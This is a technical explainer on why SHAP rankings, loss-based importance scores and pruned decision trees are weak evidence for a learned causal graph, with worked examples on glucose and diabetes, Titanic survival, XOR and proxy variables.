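The name "interventional SHAP" is easy to misread. The intervention in Janzing and colleagues' argument is on the model's inputs, and they state that Y in their equations is the system's output, not a property of the external world. Typing 140 instead of 100 into the glucose field changes the predicted probability of diabetes, but infusing glucose does not change whether the patient has the disease. Marginal SHAP describes the causal effect of the glucose input on the prediction, whereas an arrow from glucose to diabetes in a learned graph is a claim that the patient's actual glucose affects the disease.

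*Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in SHAP's own documentation by Dillon, LaRiviere, Lundberg and colleagues, simulates 10,000 customers of a subscription service and trains a boosted-tree model to predict who will renew. The three features with the highest mean absolute SHAP values were the customer's discount, the advertising money spent on the customer and the number of bugs the customer reported. In the simulation, advertising and bug reports have no effect on renewal. Discounts make renewal slightly more likely, but their SHAP values pointed towards cancellation when the discount was large, because sales staff gave larger discounts to customers who were already losing interest.

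If an analyst raises the advertising figure in the input and reruns the model, the predicted chance of renewal will tend to go up. This is a proper experiment on the model, and it correctly shows that the advertising figure influences the prediction. But a company that spends more on real advertising will see no change in renewals, and the analyst could not have learned this by rerunning the model.

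SHAP did match the true causal effect of one feature, the state of the regional economy. Dillon and colleagues explain that this was because the economy was independent of the other measured features and of the unmeasured confounders. We can check independence from the measured features in the data, but establishing independence from unmeasured confounders requires an experiment or knowledge of how the data were generated.

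### Testing a claim about the model

Even claims about the prediction are safer when they are based on running the model than on reading its SHAP values. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves that SHAP values can be useless for telling whether the output will rise, fall or stay the same when one feature moves a little from its present value.

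The theorem covers attribution methods with two properties, both of which SHAP has. *Completeness* means that the shares add up to the gap between the prediction and the average prediction. *Linearity* means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's share is the one it would get from its own function alone. The theorem also has two conditions:

1. The feature can vary over an interval around its present value, and some of the comparison data lie outside that interval.
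2. The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question inside the interval with piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

An analyst might use only SHAP values to decide between two kinds of local behaviour, such as a rising and a falling output. The theorem shows that the worst-case chance of recognising a rising model and the worst-case chance of recognising a falling one add up to at most 1, which the analyst could achieve by flipping a coin.

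Two models with a single feature x, uniform between −1 and 1, show why. The first is f(x) = x. Its average prediction is 0 and its prediction at x = 0.5 is 0.5, so by completeness the SHAP value there is 0.5. The second is f(x) = 3x below zero and f(x) = −x above it. Its average prediction is −1 and its prediction at x = 0.5 is −0.5, so the SHAP value is again 0.5. A small increase in x from 0.5 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. The SHAP value cannot distinguish them because it compares the prediction with an average that includes cases far from x = 0.5.

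A SHAP value of zero also does not show that a feature is irrelevant to the prediction. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives examples in which fixing one feature guarantees the prediction, yet that feature's SHAP value is 0.

SHAP does recover a model's behaviour if the analyst knows that the model is linear. The theorem also concerns single rows rather than a mean over the data, and it is a worst-case guarantee, so SHAP values may still be informative for a particular trained model. Later papers sometimes misreport the theorem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that rankings of correlated features cannot be stable across equally good models. It describes the earlier theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP satisfies both.

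Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether trained models behave better than the worst case. They trained small neural networks on five standard tabular datasets and larger ones on three image datasets, then checked whether SHAP could identify which way a feature moved the output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. On the tabular datasets, simpler methods such as the gradient (the slope of the output at the case being explained) sometimes did much better.

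Bilodeau and colleagues propose querying the model repeatedly instead. The analyst tries random values of a feature near its present one and checks whether the output changes. Suppose the output can change by at most L times the change in the input, the analyst searches a range of length δ, and a change of size ε matters. Then n queries detect a sensitive model with a probability of at least 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ and never flag an insensitive one. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries reach 92%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that have to move together. For ten features, they estimate that reaching over 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries, which is still practical for a fast model.

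Tree-based models break the assumption about L because their output jumps at each split. But they are easier to check. Their output can change only at a split, so for a given row, the analyst can list all the thresholds for a feature and try one value in each gap between them.

### What the scores imply about association

A paper that reports a SHAP ranking as validation usually wants to go beyond the model, to the relation between the features and the outcome. Ewald and colleagues work out when feature importance scores permit this. They study scores based on the model's loss, that is, how much worse it predicts the real outcome without the feature. One of these is SAGE, which uses the Shapley formula to divide the model's predictive performance, rather than a single prediction, among the features. SAGE can measure a feature on its own, compared with no features at all, or average its contribution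 over all sets of other features. Their main results are as follows:

| Score | How it removes information | A non-zero score implies | A zero score implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | Shuffles the feature's column | Association with the outcome, if the feature is independent of the others given the outcome | No association, if the feature is also independent of the others overall (C) |
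| Conditional importance | Redraws the feature in keeping with the others | Association given all other features | No association given all other features (C) |
| Leave-one-out | Refits the model without the feature | Association given all other features (S or C) | No association given all other features (C) |
| Conditional SAGE, feature on its own | Averages out the other features in keeping with it | Association with the outcome (S or C) | No association (C) |
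| Marginal SAGE, feature on its own | Averages out the other features independently of it | Association, if the feature is independent of the others (S or C) | No association, if the feature is independent of the others (C) |
| Conditional SAGE, all sets | Same as for conditional SAGE above | Association given at least one set of other features, possibly the empty set (S or C) | No association given any set (C) |
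| Marginal SAGE, all sets | Same as for marginal SAGE above | No clear rule | No clear rule |

S and C mark results that require the best possible model under squared error and cross-entropy, respectively. Under squared error, the best model predicts the outcome's conditional mean. It may ignore a feature that changes only the outcome's spread, so a zero score doesn't establish independence. Under cross-entropy, the best model predicts the outcome's whole conditional distribution. Analysts can't be sure their model is the best possible, and importance scores estimated from a finite sample are rarely exactly zero, so analysts also need confidence intervals. Ewald and colleagues also advise computing the scores on test data, because pure noise features can look important on the training data.

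The example of f = x1 − x2 with copied features shows why permutation importance needs its extra condition. The outcome is independent of both features, but shuffling x1 breaks its match with x2 and raises the squared error from 1 to 3. The permutation importance of x1 is therefore 2, even though x1 is unrelated to the outcome.

The table omits the mean absolute SHAP value, the score behind most published rankings. This score depends on the prediction function and ignores the true outcomes, as Ewald and colleagues note. A model that has memorised noise can have large SHAP values for noisy features, and only a comparison with fresh outcomes would reveal the problem. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), describing *xplainfi*, a software package for these loss-based scores, add that even a well-estimated importance score does not imply a causal effect.

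Conditional importance and leave-one-out are the most suitable scores for checking whether a graph is right to join a feature to the outcome. They measure the feature's association with the outcome given all the other features, and under faithfulness only members of the outcome's Markov boundary have such an association. The versions of SAGE that average over all feature sets are less specific because, as *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains, a Shapley average distributes shared predictive information among correlated variables. Rain would therefore receive a positive conditional SAGE value for braking distance, although it adds nothing once the wetness of the road is known. Leave-one-out would correctly give it zero. But if two columns are near-copies of each other, leave-one-out gives both a score near zero, because each can replace the other. The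 analyst should then leave them out together.

Ewald and colleagues' example of the exclusive-or function, XOR, separates the two kinds of association completely. Toss two fair coins, X1 and X2, and let Y be 1 if exactly one of them lands heads and 0 otherwise. Knowing X1 alone is no help in predicting Y, and the same goes for X2, but together they determine Y. For a perfect model, the scores for X1 are:

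- SAGE for X1 on its own is zero, correctly implying that X1 and Y are independent.
- Conditional importance and leave-one-out are non-zero, correctly implying that X1 and Y are associated given X2.
- Permutation importance is non-zero, although X1 and Y are independent. The extra condition fails here, because once Y is known, each coin reveals the other.
- SHAP gives each coin +0.25 when the prediction is 1 and −0.25 when it is 0, so both have a mean absolute value of 0.25. The coins are independent, so the marginal and conditional forms agree.

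If the coins cause Y, the SHAP ranking is right about them and the PC algorithm is wrong. PC's first tests find all three pairs independent, so it returns a graph with no edges. Faithfulness fails because the effect of X1 on Y is positive when X2 is tails and negative when X2 is heads, and the two effects cancel exactly. An analyst who sees a well-predicted outcome with no edges in the graph should suspect the graph.

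The ranking still doesn't show causal direction. Each of the three variables is the XOR of the other two, so a model that predicted X1 from X2 and Y would be just as accurate, and both of its features would score 0.25.

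## Growing, pruning and reading a decision tree

Studies that check a learned graph often present a pruned decision tree alongside the SHAP ranking. The meaning of the order of the tree's splits depends on how the algorithm grows and prunes the tree. The tree may seem like more direct evidence than the ranking because readers can follow its splits from top to bottom, much as they follow the arrows in a graph.

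### Choosing a split

A classification tree begins with every row in one group, called the root. The algorithm tries splitting the group on each feature at each threshold, keeps the split that best separates the outcomes, and repeats the search inside each of the two new groups. The groups left at the end are called leaves. The tree's prediction for a leaf is the share of each outcome among its training rows.

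scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, a manual page for a widely used machine learning library, defines the Gini impurity of a group as

H = Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ),

where pₖ is the share of the group's rows with outcome k. With two outcomes this equals 2p(1 − p), the chance that two rows drawn at random (with replacement) differ in outcome. It is 0 in a group where everyone has the same outcome and 0.5 in an evenly mixed one. The algorithm picks the split that gives the lowest average impurity, weighting the two new groups by size.

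| Group on the Titanic | Passengers | Survived | Share | Gini impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 891 | 342 | 0.384 | 0.473 |
| Women | 314 | 233 | 0.742 | 0.383 |
| Men | 577 | 109 | 0.189 | 0.306 |

Splitting on sex reduces the average impurity by 0.140, to (314 × 0.383 + 577 × 0.306)/891 = 0.333. The best split on ticket class, third class against the other two, reduces it only to 0.424, so the tree splits on sex first. The calculation uses counts of survivors but no information about why they survived.

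### What pruning keeps

If nothing stops it, the algorithm can go on splitting until it has memorised the training rows. Cost-complexity pruning, which scikit-learn takes from the 1984 book *Classification and Regression Trees* by Breiman, Friedman, Olshen and Stone, cuts the tree back by minimising

R(T) + α·(number of leaves),

where R(T) is the tree's error on the training data and α is a penalty that the analyst sets, usually by cross-validation. For each branch, the algorithm works out how much error the branch removes per extra leaf. It cuts the branch with the smallest gain, recalculates, and stops when every remaining branch gains more than α.

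The pruned tree can depend on how the error R is defined. One small Titanic tree splits on sex and then splits the women by class. Of the 170 women in first and second class, 161 survived, against 72 of the 144 in third. scikit-learn uses impurity for R, and the class split lowers impurity over the whole table by 0.035, so the split stays for any α below 0.035. Traditionally, R is the misclassification rate. Predicting that all the women survive makes 81 errors, and the tree with the class split also makes 81, 9 in the upper classes and 72 in third. Pruning therefore removes the class split at any positive α, even though 95% of the women in the upper classes survived and only 50% of those in third did.

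The penalty also favours common features over rare ones. Suppose 1% of patients have an exposure that raises their risk of a disease from 10% to 60%. Half the patients carry a marker that doesn't cause the disease, but the risk is 18% among patients with the marker and 3% among those without it. Splitting on the exposure reduces impurity by 0.005, and splitting on the marker reduces it by 0.011. Pruning on impurity with α = 0.01 would keep the split on the marker and remove the split on the exposure.

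### Depth is not causal order

Salgado and colleagues say their tree's order of splits, sex and then class and age, mirrors the main causal pathways in their graph. The glucose example shows why the order of splits need not match the causal order. Breakfast and diabetes are independent, so a tree that predicts diabetes gains nothing by splitting on breakfast at the root. Given unlimited data, it splits first on glucose, at a reading of about 136. Roughly 84% of patients above that threshold have diabetes, compared with 3% below.

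Among patients with high glucose readings, the best next split is on breakfast, at a carbohydrate content of about 90. About half of the patients who ate more than that have diabetes, compared with 94% of those who ate less. The tree therefore puts glucose above breakfast, even though breakfast comes first and affects glucose.

A split on B below a split on A means that B adds information about the outcome within a group that A defines, not that A causes B or comes before it. Sex sits above ticket class in the Titanic tree because it better separates survivors from those who died.

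Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) point out in *Conditional variable importance for random forests* that a tree's first split depends only on each feature's own association with the outcome. Each later split depends on the association given only the earlier splits in its branch. Ranking features by depth therefore compares a marginal association at the top with conditional associations further down, each measured in a different subgroup.

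### Correlated features: greedy choice and masking

Tree algorithms are greedy, meaning they choose the best split available at each step and never revisit it. Strobl and colleagues simulated how this affects correlated features. The outcome was a weighted sum of twelve features plus noise. Features 1 to 4 had correlations of 0.9 with one another and weights of 5, 5, 2 and 0. Features 5 to 8 were independent, with weights of −5, −5, −2 and 0. Features 9 to 12 all had weights of 0.

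Feature 4 contributes nothing to the outcome, yet its covariance with the outcome is 0.9 × (5 + 5 + 2) = 10.8. The covariance is −5 for feature 5, which contributes a great deal to the outcome. In forests where the trees could compare several features at each split, the first split used feature 4 more often than feature 5.

Choosing splits greedily therefore places a feature higher in the tree when it correlates with several influential features, and lower when it predicts the outcome only in combination with others. In the XOR example, splitting on either coin at the root doesn't reduce impurity, even though the two coins together determine the outcome.

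For the correlated features, Strobl and colleagues propose conditional permutation importance, which shuffles a feature only among rows that are similar on the features correlated with it. In their simulation, this gave features 1 and 2 nearly the same importance as features 5 and 6, as expected from their weights, but left some excess importance on feature 4.

Another remedy is to search for the best whole tree instead of the best next split. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ trees of depth 4 on only 20 features. An optimal tree can find the XOR pattern, but it is still optimised for prediction, so it may split on a good proxy for a cause.

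An informative feature can also get a low importance score because it is correlated with another feature, an effect called masking. *Mean decrease in impurity*, the usual importance score for trees, adds up the impurity reductions at all of a feature's splits, weighted by the share of rows that reach each one. In the small Titanic tree, sex scores 0.140 and class 0.035. *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) considers a feature X1 that determines the outcome and a slightly noisy copy, X2. A tree that can use both always splits on X1, which leaves nothing for X2 to explain, so X2 scores 0 although it is nearly as informative. A cause recorded with measurement error can score 0 in the same way when the tree can split on a less noisy proxy.

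Masking can reorder a ranking even without noise or sampling error. The same work ranks the seven segments of a digital display by how much they help identify the digit shown. If the trees pick features at random, segment 1 scores 0.41 and segment 7 scores 0.37. If they always take the best available split, segment 1 drops to 0.31 and segment 7 stays at 0.37, so the order reverses. The digit determines which segments light up, so both rankings contain only effects of the outcome.

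The masked feature's score is always too low. *Boosted decision trees* (2022), a review, describes a remedy called surrogate splits, in which the analyst finds, for each split in the tree, the split on another feature that best reproduces it. A close match means the tree could have used either feature. The analyst can also remove the top feature and refit to see which feature takes its place. Choosing split features at random eliminates masking, but according to *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021), it usually takes more trees and may reduce accuracy when many features are irrelevant.

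### Features with many possible splits

A yes-or-no feature allows one way to divide the rows. A feature with four unordered categories allows seven, and one with twenty allows 524,287. The more possible splits a feature has, the better its best one will look by chance.

In *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) simulated 120 rows with a random binary outcome and five features unrelated to it, one continuous and the others with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. Standard trees more often selected the continuous feature and those with many categories. When the researchers made the two-category feature informative, by setting the outcome's probability to 0.3 in one category and 0.7 in the other, mean decrease in impurity still failed to identify it.

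Their remedy uses conditional inference trees, which choose the feature before the split point, using the p-value of an independence test that allows for the number of categories. It also samples rows without replacement, because drawing the same row more than once creates spurious associations. With a weaker signal (probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6), permutation importance ranked the informative feature first in 41% of simulations with a standard forest and in 73% with the modified one. Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, correct the impurity score itself, and the corrected score is almost as fast to compute as the original.

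Switching to SHAP does not avoid the problem. Loecher (2020), in *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees*, trained a forest on the Titanic data with sex, class, age and the passenger's ID number. The ID has no bearing on survival, but it has a different value in every row. It received a sizable impurity importance, even after Loecher shuffled it, and a non-zero SHAP importance. Permutation importance on rows that the trees had not trained on did not have this problem. Computing SHAP on those held-out rows did not remove the ID's importance until Loecher also multiplied each SHAP value by the actual outcome before averaging.

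Deep trees are more prone to this bias. According to *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* (2019), the upper bound on the bias in impurity importance shrinks as the minimum leaf size increases, and in simulations SHAP's bias also increased with depth. A well-pruned tree may therefore be less vulnerable than a deep forest. In the Titanic data, the bias works against sex, which has only one possible split, and in favour of age and fare. This makes sex's first-place ranking more convincing and a high rank for age less convincing.

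### Many trees that predict equally well

When two features are nearly tied at a split, a few different rows can change which one the tree chooses, and with it all the splits below. Unlike the other distortions, this one doesn't shift the ranking in a consistent direction. Refitting the tree on resampled rows and counting how often each feature appears near the top gives some idea of how large the effect is.

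More broadly, very different models can fit the same data equally well. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, called this the Rashomon effect. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, points out that an analyst therefore could not determine which of these models generated the data.

Recent algorithms let us examine the competing trees directly. A *Rashomon set* contains every tree whose score, typically errors plus a penalty per leaf, is within a chosen margin of the best. Heile and colleagues' PRAXIS algorithm recovers almost all of this set on their test data, using far less time and memory than earlier methods. They also report that two earlier studies found that resampling misses many of these trees. A feature that appears in every resampled tree could therefore be absent from other trees that predict about as well. If a near-optimal tree omits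 a supposed cause, good prediction does not require that variable.

A single tree's feature ranking often represents the full set of near-optimal trees poorly. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compares feature rankings from the best tree with rankings from the best 10,000. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.7 or more on only five datasets, but on 17 when the best 100 trees replaced the single best. The top five features were more stable than the full ranking.

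Unrecorded features add to the uncertainty. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (Donnelly, Katta and colleagues, 2025) gives a credit-risk example in which the percentage of accounts carrying a balance looked clearly important when it was the only feature. As other features were added, its range of importance came to include zero. The paper's method widens the Rashomon set to bound a feature's importance while allowing for missing features, provided that the analyst can put an upper limit on how much those missing features matter. The bounds apply to the feature's importance to the best possible predictor, so they do not bound its causal effect.

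Even if the tree keeps its shape, its SHAP values are fragile when its leaves are small. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measures this by adding a few imaginary rows with unknown outcomes. If 30 of the 50 patients in a leaf are ill, adding two rows puts the share who are ill between 0.58 and 0.62. In a leaf where 3 of 5 are ill, the share could be anywhere from 0.43 to 0.71, and the SHAP values change with it.

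### Why a tree and a forest's SHAP ranking are not two witnesses

A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, which choose their splits by the same kind of rule as a single decision tree and usually learn from the same table. The tree and the forest's SHAP ranking are therefore not separate confirmations of the graph, though papers often present them that way.

In a tree with one yes-or-no split, a feature's Gini and SHAP scores depend only on q, the share of rows in the yes group, and d, the difference in outcome rates between the two groups. The split reduces Gini impurity by 2q(1 − q)d², and the feature's mean absolute SHAP value is 2q(1 − q)|d|. For sex on the Titanic, q = 0.352 and d = 0.553, so the Gini reduction is 0.140 and the mean absolute SHAP value is 0.252.

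The connection also holds in larger trees, though less neatly. One can follow a row down a tree and credit each change in the average outcome to the feature used in the split. According to Loecher, a feature's impurity importance is the average, over the training rows, of the feature's total credit for each row multiplied by that row's actual outcome. (Impurity here means the variance, which is half the Gini value when there are two outcomes.) TreeSHAP also adds up a feature's contributions, but uses Shapley's formula to remove the dependence on where in the tree the feature appears.

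*From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests* (Sutera, Louppe and colleagues, 2021) proves that impurity importance is a Shapley value when the features are categorical, the data are unlimited and the trees choose their split features at random. These Shapley values divide up the information that the features carry about the outcome, rather than a single prediction as in SHAP. The equality fails in ordinary forests because some features can mask others by being chosen for splits in their place.

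Agreement between the tree and the forest suggests that the tree's top features are not an accident of one greedy search. This is useful because single trees are unstable, and SHAP rankings can also change with the random seed. But agreement cannot expose an error that comes from the table. In the glucose example, both would rank glucose first, and more patients would only make them agree more reliably.

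### Causal trees answer a different question

The name "causal tree" can be confused with the ordinary decision trees described above. *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (Athey and Imbens, 2015) adapts regression trees to estimate how the effect of one treatment, which the analyst specifies in advance, varies between groups. The algorithm looks for splits that separate people for whom the effect is larger from people for whom it is smaller, and each leaf predicts an effect. In a randomised trial, the simplest case, this is the average outcome of the leaf's treated patients minus that of its untreated patients. Athey and Imbens use the term *honest* estimation for using one sample to choose the splits and another to estimate the effects, so that chance differences that influenced the choice of splits do not also inflate the estimates.

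Suppose a trial gives a drug to a random half of patients. Among carriers of a gene, 20% die without the drug and 10% with it. Among non-carriers, 10% die without it and 20% with it. Overall, 15% of carriers and 15% of non-carriers die, so an ordinary tree that predicts death gains nothing by splitting on the gene at the root. A causal tree would gain from that split because the drug helps carriers and harms non-carriers. If older patients die more often but the drug helps all ages equally, an ordinary tree would split on age, but a causal tree would gain nothing by doing so.

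Software can also compute importance scores and SHAP values for causal trees. CausalML's *Causal Trees/Forests Interpretation with Feature Importance and SHAP Values* computes both on a simulated randomised trial with 2,000 rows and ten features. The treatment has a separate column and is not among the ranked features. A feature's high impurity importance in a causal tree indicates that the treatment's effect varies with that feature, not that the feature causes the outcome.

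Causal trees keep some of the weaknesses of ordinary ones. *Accuracy Limits of Causal Trees for Individualized Treatment Effects* (2025) proves that when effects vary, the estimates from standard greedy splitting can be inaccurate for some people. Causal trees also require unconfounded assignment, which means that among people with the same recorded features, who gets the treatment must be unrelated to how they would fare with or without it. An analyst could choose ticket class as the treatment and estimate an effect for every group of Titanic passengers, but the estimates would be wrong if an unrecorded factor, such as knowledge of English, influenced both a passenger's ticket class and their chance of reaching a lifeboat.

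## How non-causes come to outrank causes

A variable with no effect on the outcome can rank above the outcome's causes, even with unlimited data and the most accurate model possible. Invented examples show this best, because whoever writes the equations knows what causes what. Each causal structure also leaves traces to look for in real data, though some are ambiguous.

### A proxy for several causes

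In an example from Ma and Tourani, three independent variables A, B and C cause both the outcome T and another variable, S:

T = A + B + C + noise

S = A + B + C + noise

The three causes and the two separate noise terms all have variance 4, and no arrow joins S and T. For example, A, B and C could be smoking, drinking and lack of sleep, T could be blood pressure, and S could be how old a person's skin looks. A cream that made the skin look younger would not lower blood pressure.

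Ma and Tourani score each set of features by its R², the share of T's variance that a linear regression on those features explains.

| Features in the regression | R² |
|---|---|
| One cause | 1/4 = 0.250 |
| S | 9/16 = 0.563 |
| Two causes | 1/2 = 0.500 |
| One cause and S | 7/12 = 0.583 |
| Two causes and S | 5/8 = 0.625 |
| All three causes | 3/4 = 0.750 |
| All three causes and S | 3/4 = 0.750 |

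S alone explains more than any two of the causes because it is the sum of all three plus a single noise term. But it adds nothing once the regression includes all three causes. To get each feature's Shapley value, we calculate how much it adds on average when zero, one, two or three other features are already in the regression, then average those four numbers.

| Other features already in the regression | Added by S | Added by A (same for B and C) |
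|---|---|---|
| None | 0.563 | 0.250 |
| One | 0.333 | 0.174 |
| Two | 0.125 | 0.111 |
| Three | 0 | 0.125 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.255 | 0.165 |

S comes first by a wide margin, mostly because of the orders in which it enters early.

A decision tree would also put S at the root, because splitting on S explains the most variance. For Gaussian variables like these, splitting the rows at a feature's median explains 2/π, or about 64%, of the variance that a regression on the feature explains. That is 0.358 for S and 0.159 for each cause.

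Mean absolute SHAP values divide up the model's predictions rather than R², so the ranking here depends on whether the value function is marginal or conditional. The best model of T from all four features is A + B + C, which puts no weight on S. Marginal SHAP therefore scores S at 0 and each cause at 1.60. Conditional SHAP still narrowly ranks S first, at 1.21 against 1.15 for each cause.

Marginal SHAP gets this right only because the table includes every cause. If nobody had recorded C, the best model would be (A + B + S)/2, because S would hold the only remaining information about C. Marginal SHAP would then rank S first at 1.60, with A and B at 0.80 each. The learned graph would contain the same error. Conditioning on A, B or both would not separate S from T, so the PC algorithm would keep an edge between them, and an analyst who had made T a sink would get the arrow S → T, which marks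 S as a direct cause.

When the table includes all the causes, refitting the model without S leaves its accuracy unchanged, which shows that S is a proxy. When C is missing, dropping S reduces R² from 0.625 to 0.5, just as dropping a real cause might. No test on the available columns could then distinguish S from a cause.

### An indirect cause that outranks the direct ones

Ma and Tourani's other example has the graph C → A → T and C → B → T. C takes the values 1 to 4 with equal probability. A is usually 1 when C is 3 or 4, and B is usually 1 when C is 2 or 4, each with a 5% chance of an exception. T is 1 with probability 0.9 if A and B are equal, and 0.05 or 0.15 if they differ. The score this time is the share of cases that the best possible classifier gets right.

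| Features known | Share of cases right |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| A or B | 0.525 |
| C | 0.82 |
| C and one of A and B | 0.86 |
| A and B | 0.90 |
| All three | 0.90 |

C has a Shapley value of about 0.22, and A and B have about 0.09 each, so the indirect cause scores higher than both direct causes combined. A is nearly useless without B because the outcome depends on whether the two match, whereas C is a good indicator of both. A decision tree would split on C first for the same reason. (The paper's value of 0.0525 for A alone is a misprint.)

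Whether this ranking is wrong depends on the claim the analyst wrote down beforehand. C is a counterexample to the claim that the top-ranked features are direct causes, but the ranking is fairly accurate for total effects. Changing C from 1 to 2 reduces the probability that T is 1 from 82% to 13%, whereas changing A from 0 to 1 raises it only from 47.5% to 52.5%, averaged over B.

Features with equal causal effects can receive very different Shapley values. *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) considers the chain X1 → X2 → X3 → Y, where each variable equals the previous one plus independent noise of variance 1. Raising any of the three features by one unit raises Y by one unit, so their total effects are equal. Their Shapley values, in units of explained variance, are 2/6, 5/6 and 11/6. X3 scores more than five times as high as X1 because it also carries the noise added at X2 and X3.

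Analysts often measure both a cause, such as a treatment or a gene, and a mediator it acts through, and the mediator can then outrank the cause. In a simulation in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026), a genetic variable G affects the outcome partly through a mediator D, and the model explains 88% of the outcome's variance. Dividing this with marginal Shapley values gives 0.66 to D and 0.11 to G, while conditional values give 0.50 to D and 0.25 to G. Asymmetric Shapley values, which require causes to enter before their effects, reverse the ranking, with 0.26 for D and 0.48 for G. All three divisions describe the same data, so a low rank for an upstream variable is poor evidence against a claim that it has a large total effect.

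As with the proxy, refitting helps identify an indirect cause whose whole effect runs through recorded variables. In Ma and Tourani's example, leaving out C does not reduce accuracy, while leaving out A reduces it from 0.90 to 0.86.

### What the average loses

In both of Ma and Tourani's examples, the calculation contains evidence that the top feature is not a direct cause. In one example, S adds nothing once A, B and C are known, and in the other, C adds nothing once A and B are known. The last step hides this evidence by averaging the zeros with larger numbers.

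Their Theorem 4 generalizes this. A *term* is the amount that a feature X adds to performance when a set K of features is already known. The theorem assumes faithfulness and a performance measure that peaks only when the model has the right conditional distribution of the outcome. Under these assumptions, a term is zero exactly when X and the outcome are independent given K. If an edge joins X to the outcome, no set K makes them independent, so every term is positive. If no edge joins them, at least one set K makes them independent, so at least one term is zero.

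The PC algorithm deletes edges by the same rule, so the terms of the Shapley value contain the same information as the algorithm's conditional independence tests. In the proxy example, the smallest term for S is 0, while the smallest for A is 0.021, which is what A adds when only S is known. Ranking features by their smallest term would put the three causes ahead of S, but averaging the terms reverses that order.

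A feature has a Shapley value of zero only if it has no path to the outcome, because only then is every term zero. A feature with a positive Shapley value may be a cause, an effect, a proxy or something more remote, and the size of the value does not indicate which.

Zheng and Raskutti propose keeping the smallest term instead of the average to find features that are redundant for prediction. They assume faithfulness and that the outcome affects none of the features. The glucose example violates the second assumption because diabetes affects the glucose reading. Breakfast on its own adds nothing to a prediction of diabetes, so its smallest term is zero, but it is far from redundant once the glucose reading is known. The zero correctly shows only that no edge joins breakfast and diabetes.

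For someone checking a learned graph, there are three practical difficulties with using the terms directly:

- A table with eight features has 128 terms per feature, and the analyst needs a statistical test for each one or some way of combining them.
- The performance measure has to be suitable. Classification accuracy doesn't satisfy the theorem's condition, because information that moves a probability from 0.6 to 0.9 leaves the predicted class unchanged. (In the example with C, which uses accuracy, the zeros happen to fall in the right places.)
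- The terms are positive for direct causes and direct effects alike, so they say nothing about direction.

Even a perfect set of terms would largely repeat the tests that PC had already run on the same table.

### A feature that explains away a symptom

In the breakfast example from Martin and Haufe, breakfast gains its importance because glucose is a collider. From their equations, the probability of diabetes given a glucose reading G and a breakfast with carbohydrate content C is

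P(Y = 1 | G, C) = σ(0.4·(G − 0.4·C) − 43.7),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. The minus sign in front of 0.4·C means that, for a given reading, more breakfast always implies less diabetes.

Among patients with a reading of 125, about 7% have diabetes. The table gives these patients' probability of diabetes once we also know what they ate, along with the conditional SHAP values for a model that has learned the formula exactly.

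| Carbohydrates at breakfast | Probability of diabetes | SHAP value of breakfast | SHAP value of glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 96% | +0.44 | +0.36 |
| 60 | 3% | −0.02 | −0.10 |
| 100 | Near 0 | −0.04 | −0.11 |

After a breakfast of 20, healthy patients would average 93 and diabetic patients 133, so a reading of 125 points strongly to diabetes. But after a breakfast of 100, healthy patients would average 125.

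On a SHAP plot of the whole population, large breakfasts have negative values. Someone who interpreted the plot causally would conclude that a big breakfast protects against diabetes. Martin and Haufe propose a corrected Shapley value that gives breakfast no importance, but computing it requires knowing the causal graph.

The sign of this problem is a feature that has no association with the outcome on its own but matters a great deal in the full model. In this example, the learned graph would also reveal the problem, since PC leaves no edge between breakfast and diabetes. The sign is not conclusive, because the two coins that determine an exclusive-or outcome show the same pattern and may well be its causes.

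Collider bias can also distort the SHAP values of a real cause. In another of Martin and Haufe's simulations, a higher body mass index (BMI) raises the risk of type 2 diabetes, from 12% at a BMI of 25 to 27% at 35. Diabetes and BMI both raise blood glucose and average blood sugar, and the model predicts diabetes from BMI and these two measurements. A patient with an average blood sugar reading of 17 almost certainly has diabetes if their BMI is 25 but almost certainly doesn't if it is 35, because a BMI of 35 is enough to explain the reading. The SHAP values for BMI therefore have the wrong sign, which makes a high BMI appear to protect against diabetes.

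A ranking by mean absolute SHAP value would hide this error, because absolute values have no sign. BMI could rank high and seem to confirm the graph's arrow BMI → diabetes, even though the model associates high BMI with less diabetes. An analyst should check the sign as well as the rank. A sign that reverses when other features enter the model suggests a collider or a confounder.

Martin and Haufe found a milder version in data on the concentrations of eight proteins, whose causal relations biologists have largely worked out. When the protein PKC is considered alone, higher levels of it go with slightly higher levels of another protein, PKA. In the Shapley values, this relationship becomes mixed or even negative. Several colliders between the two proteins in the accepted graph plausibly explain the change, if that graph is right.

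### An effect of the outcome

Statisticians call a feature like breakfast a *suppressor*, because the model uses it to remove unwanted variation from another feature. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a minimal example. Let s be the outcome and d be noise unrelated to it, and suppose the table contains x1 = s + d and x2 = d. The formula x1 − x2 then recovers s exactly and gives the two features weights of equal size, although x2 contains no information about s.

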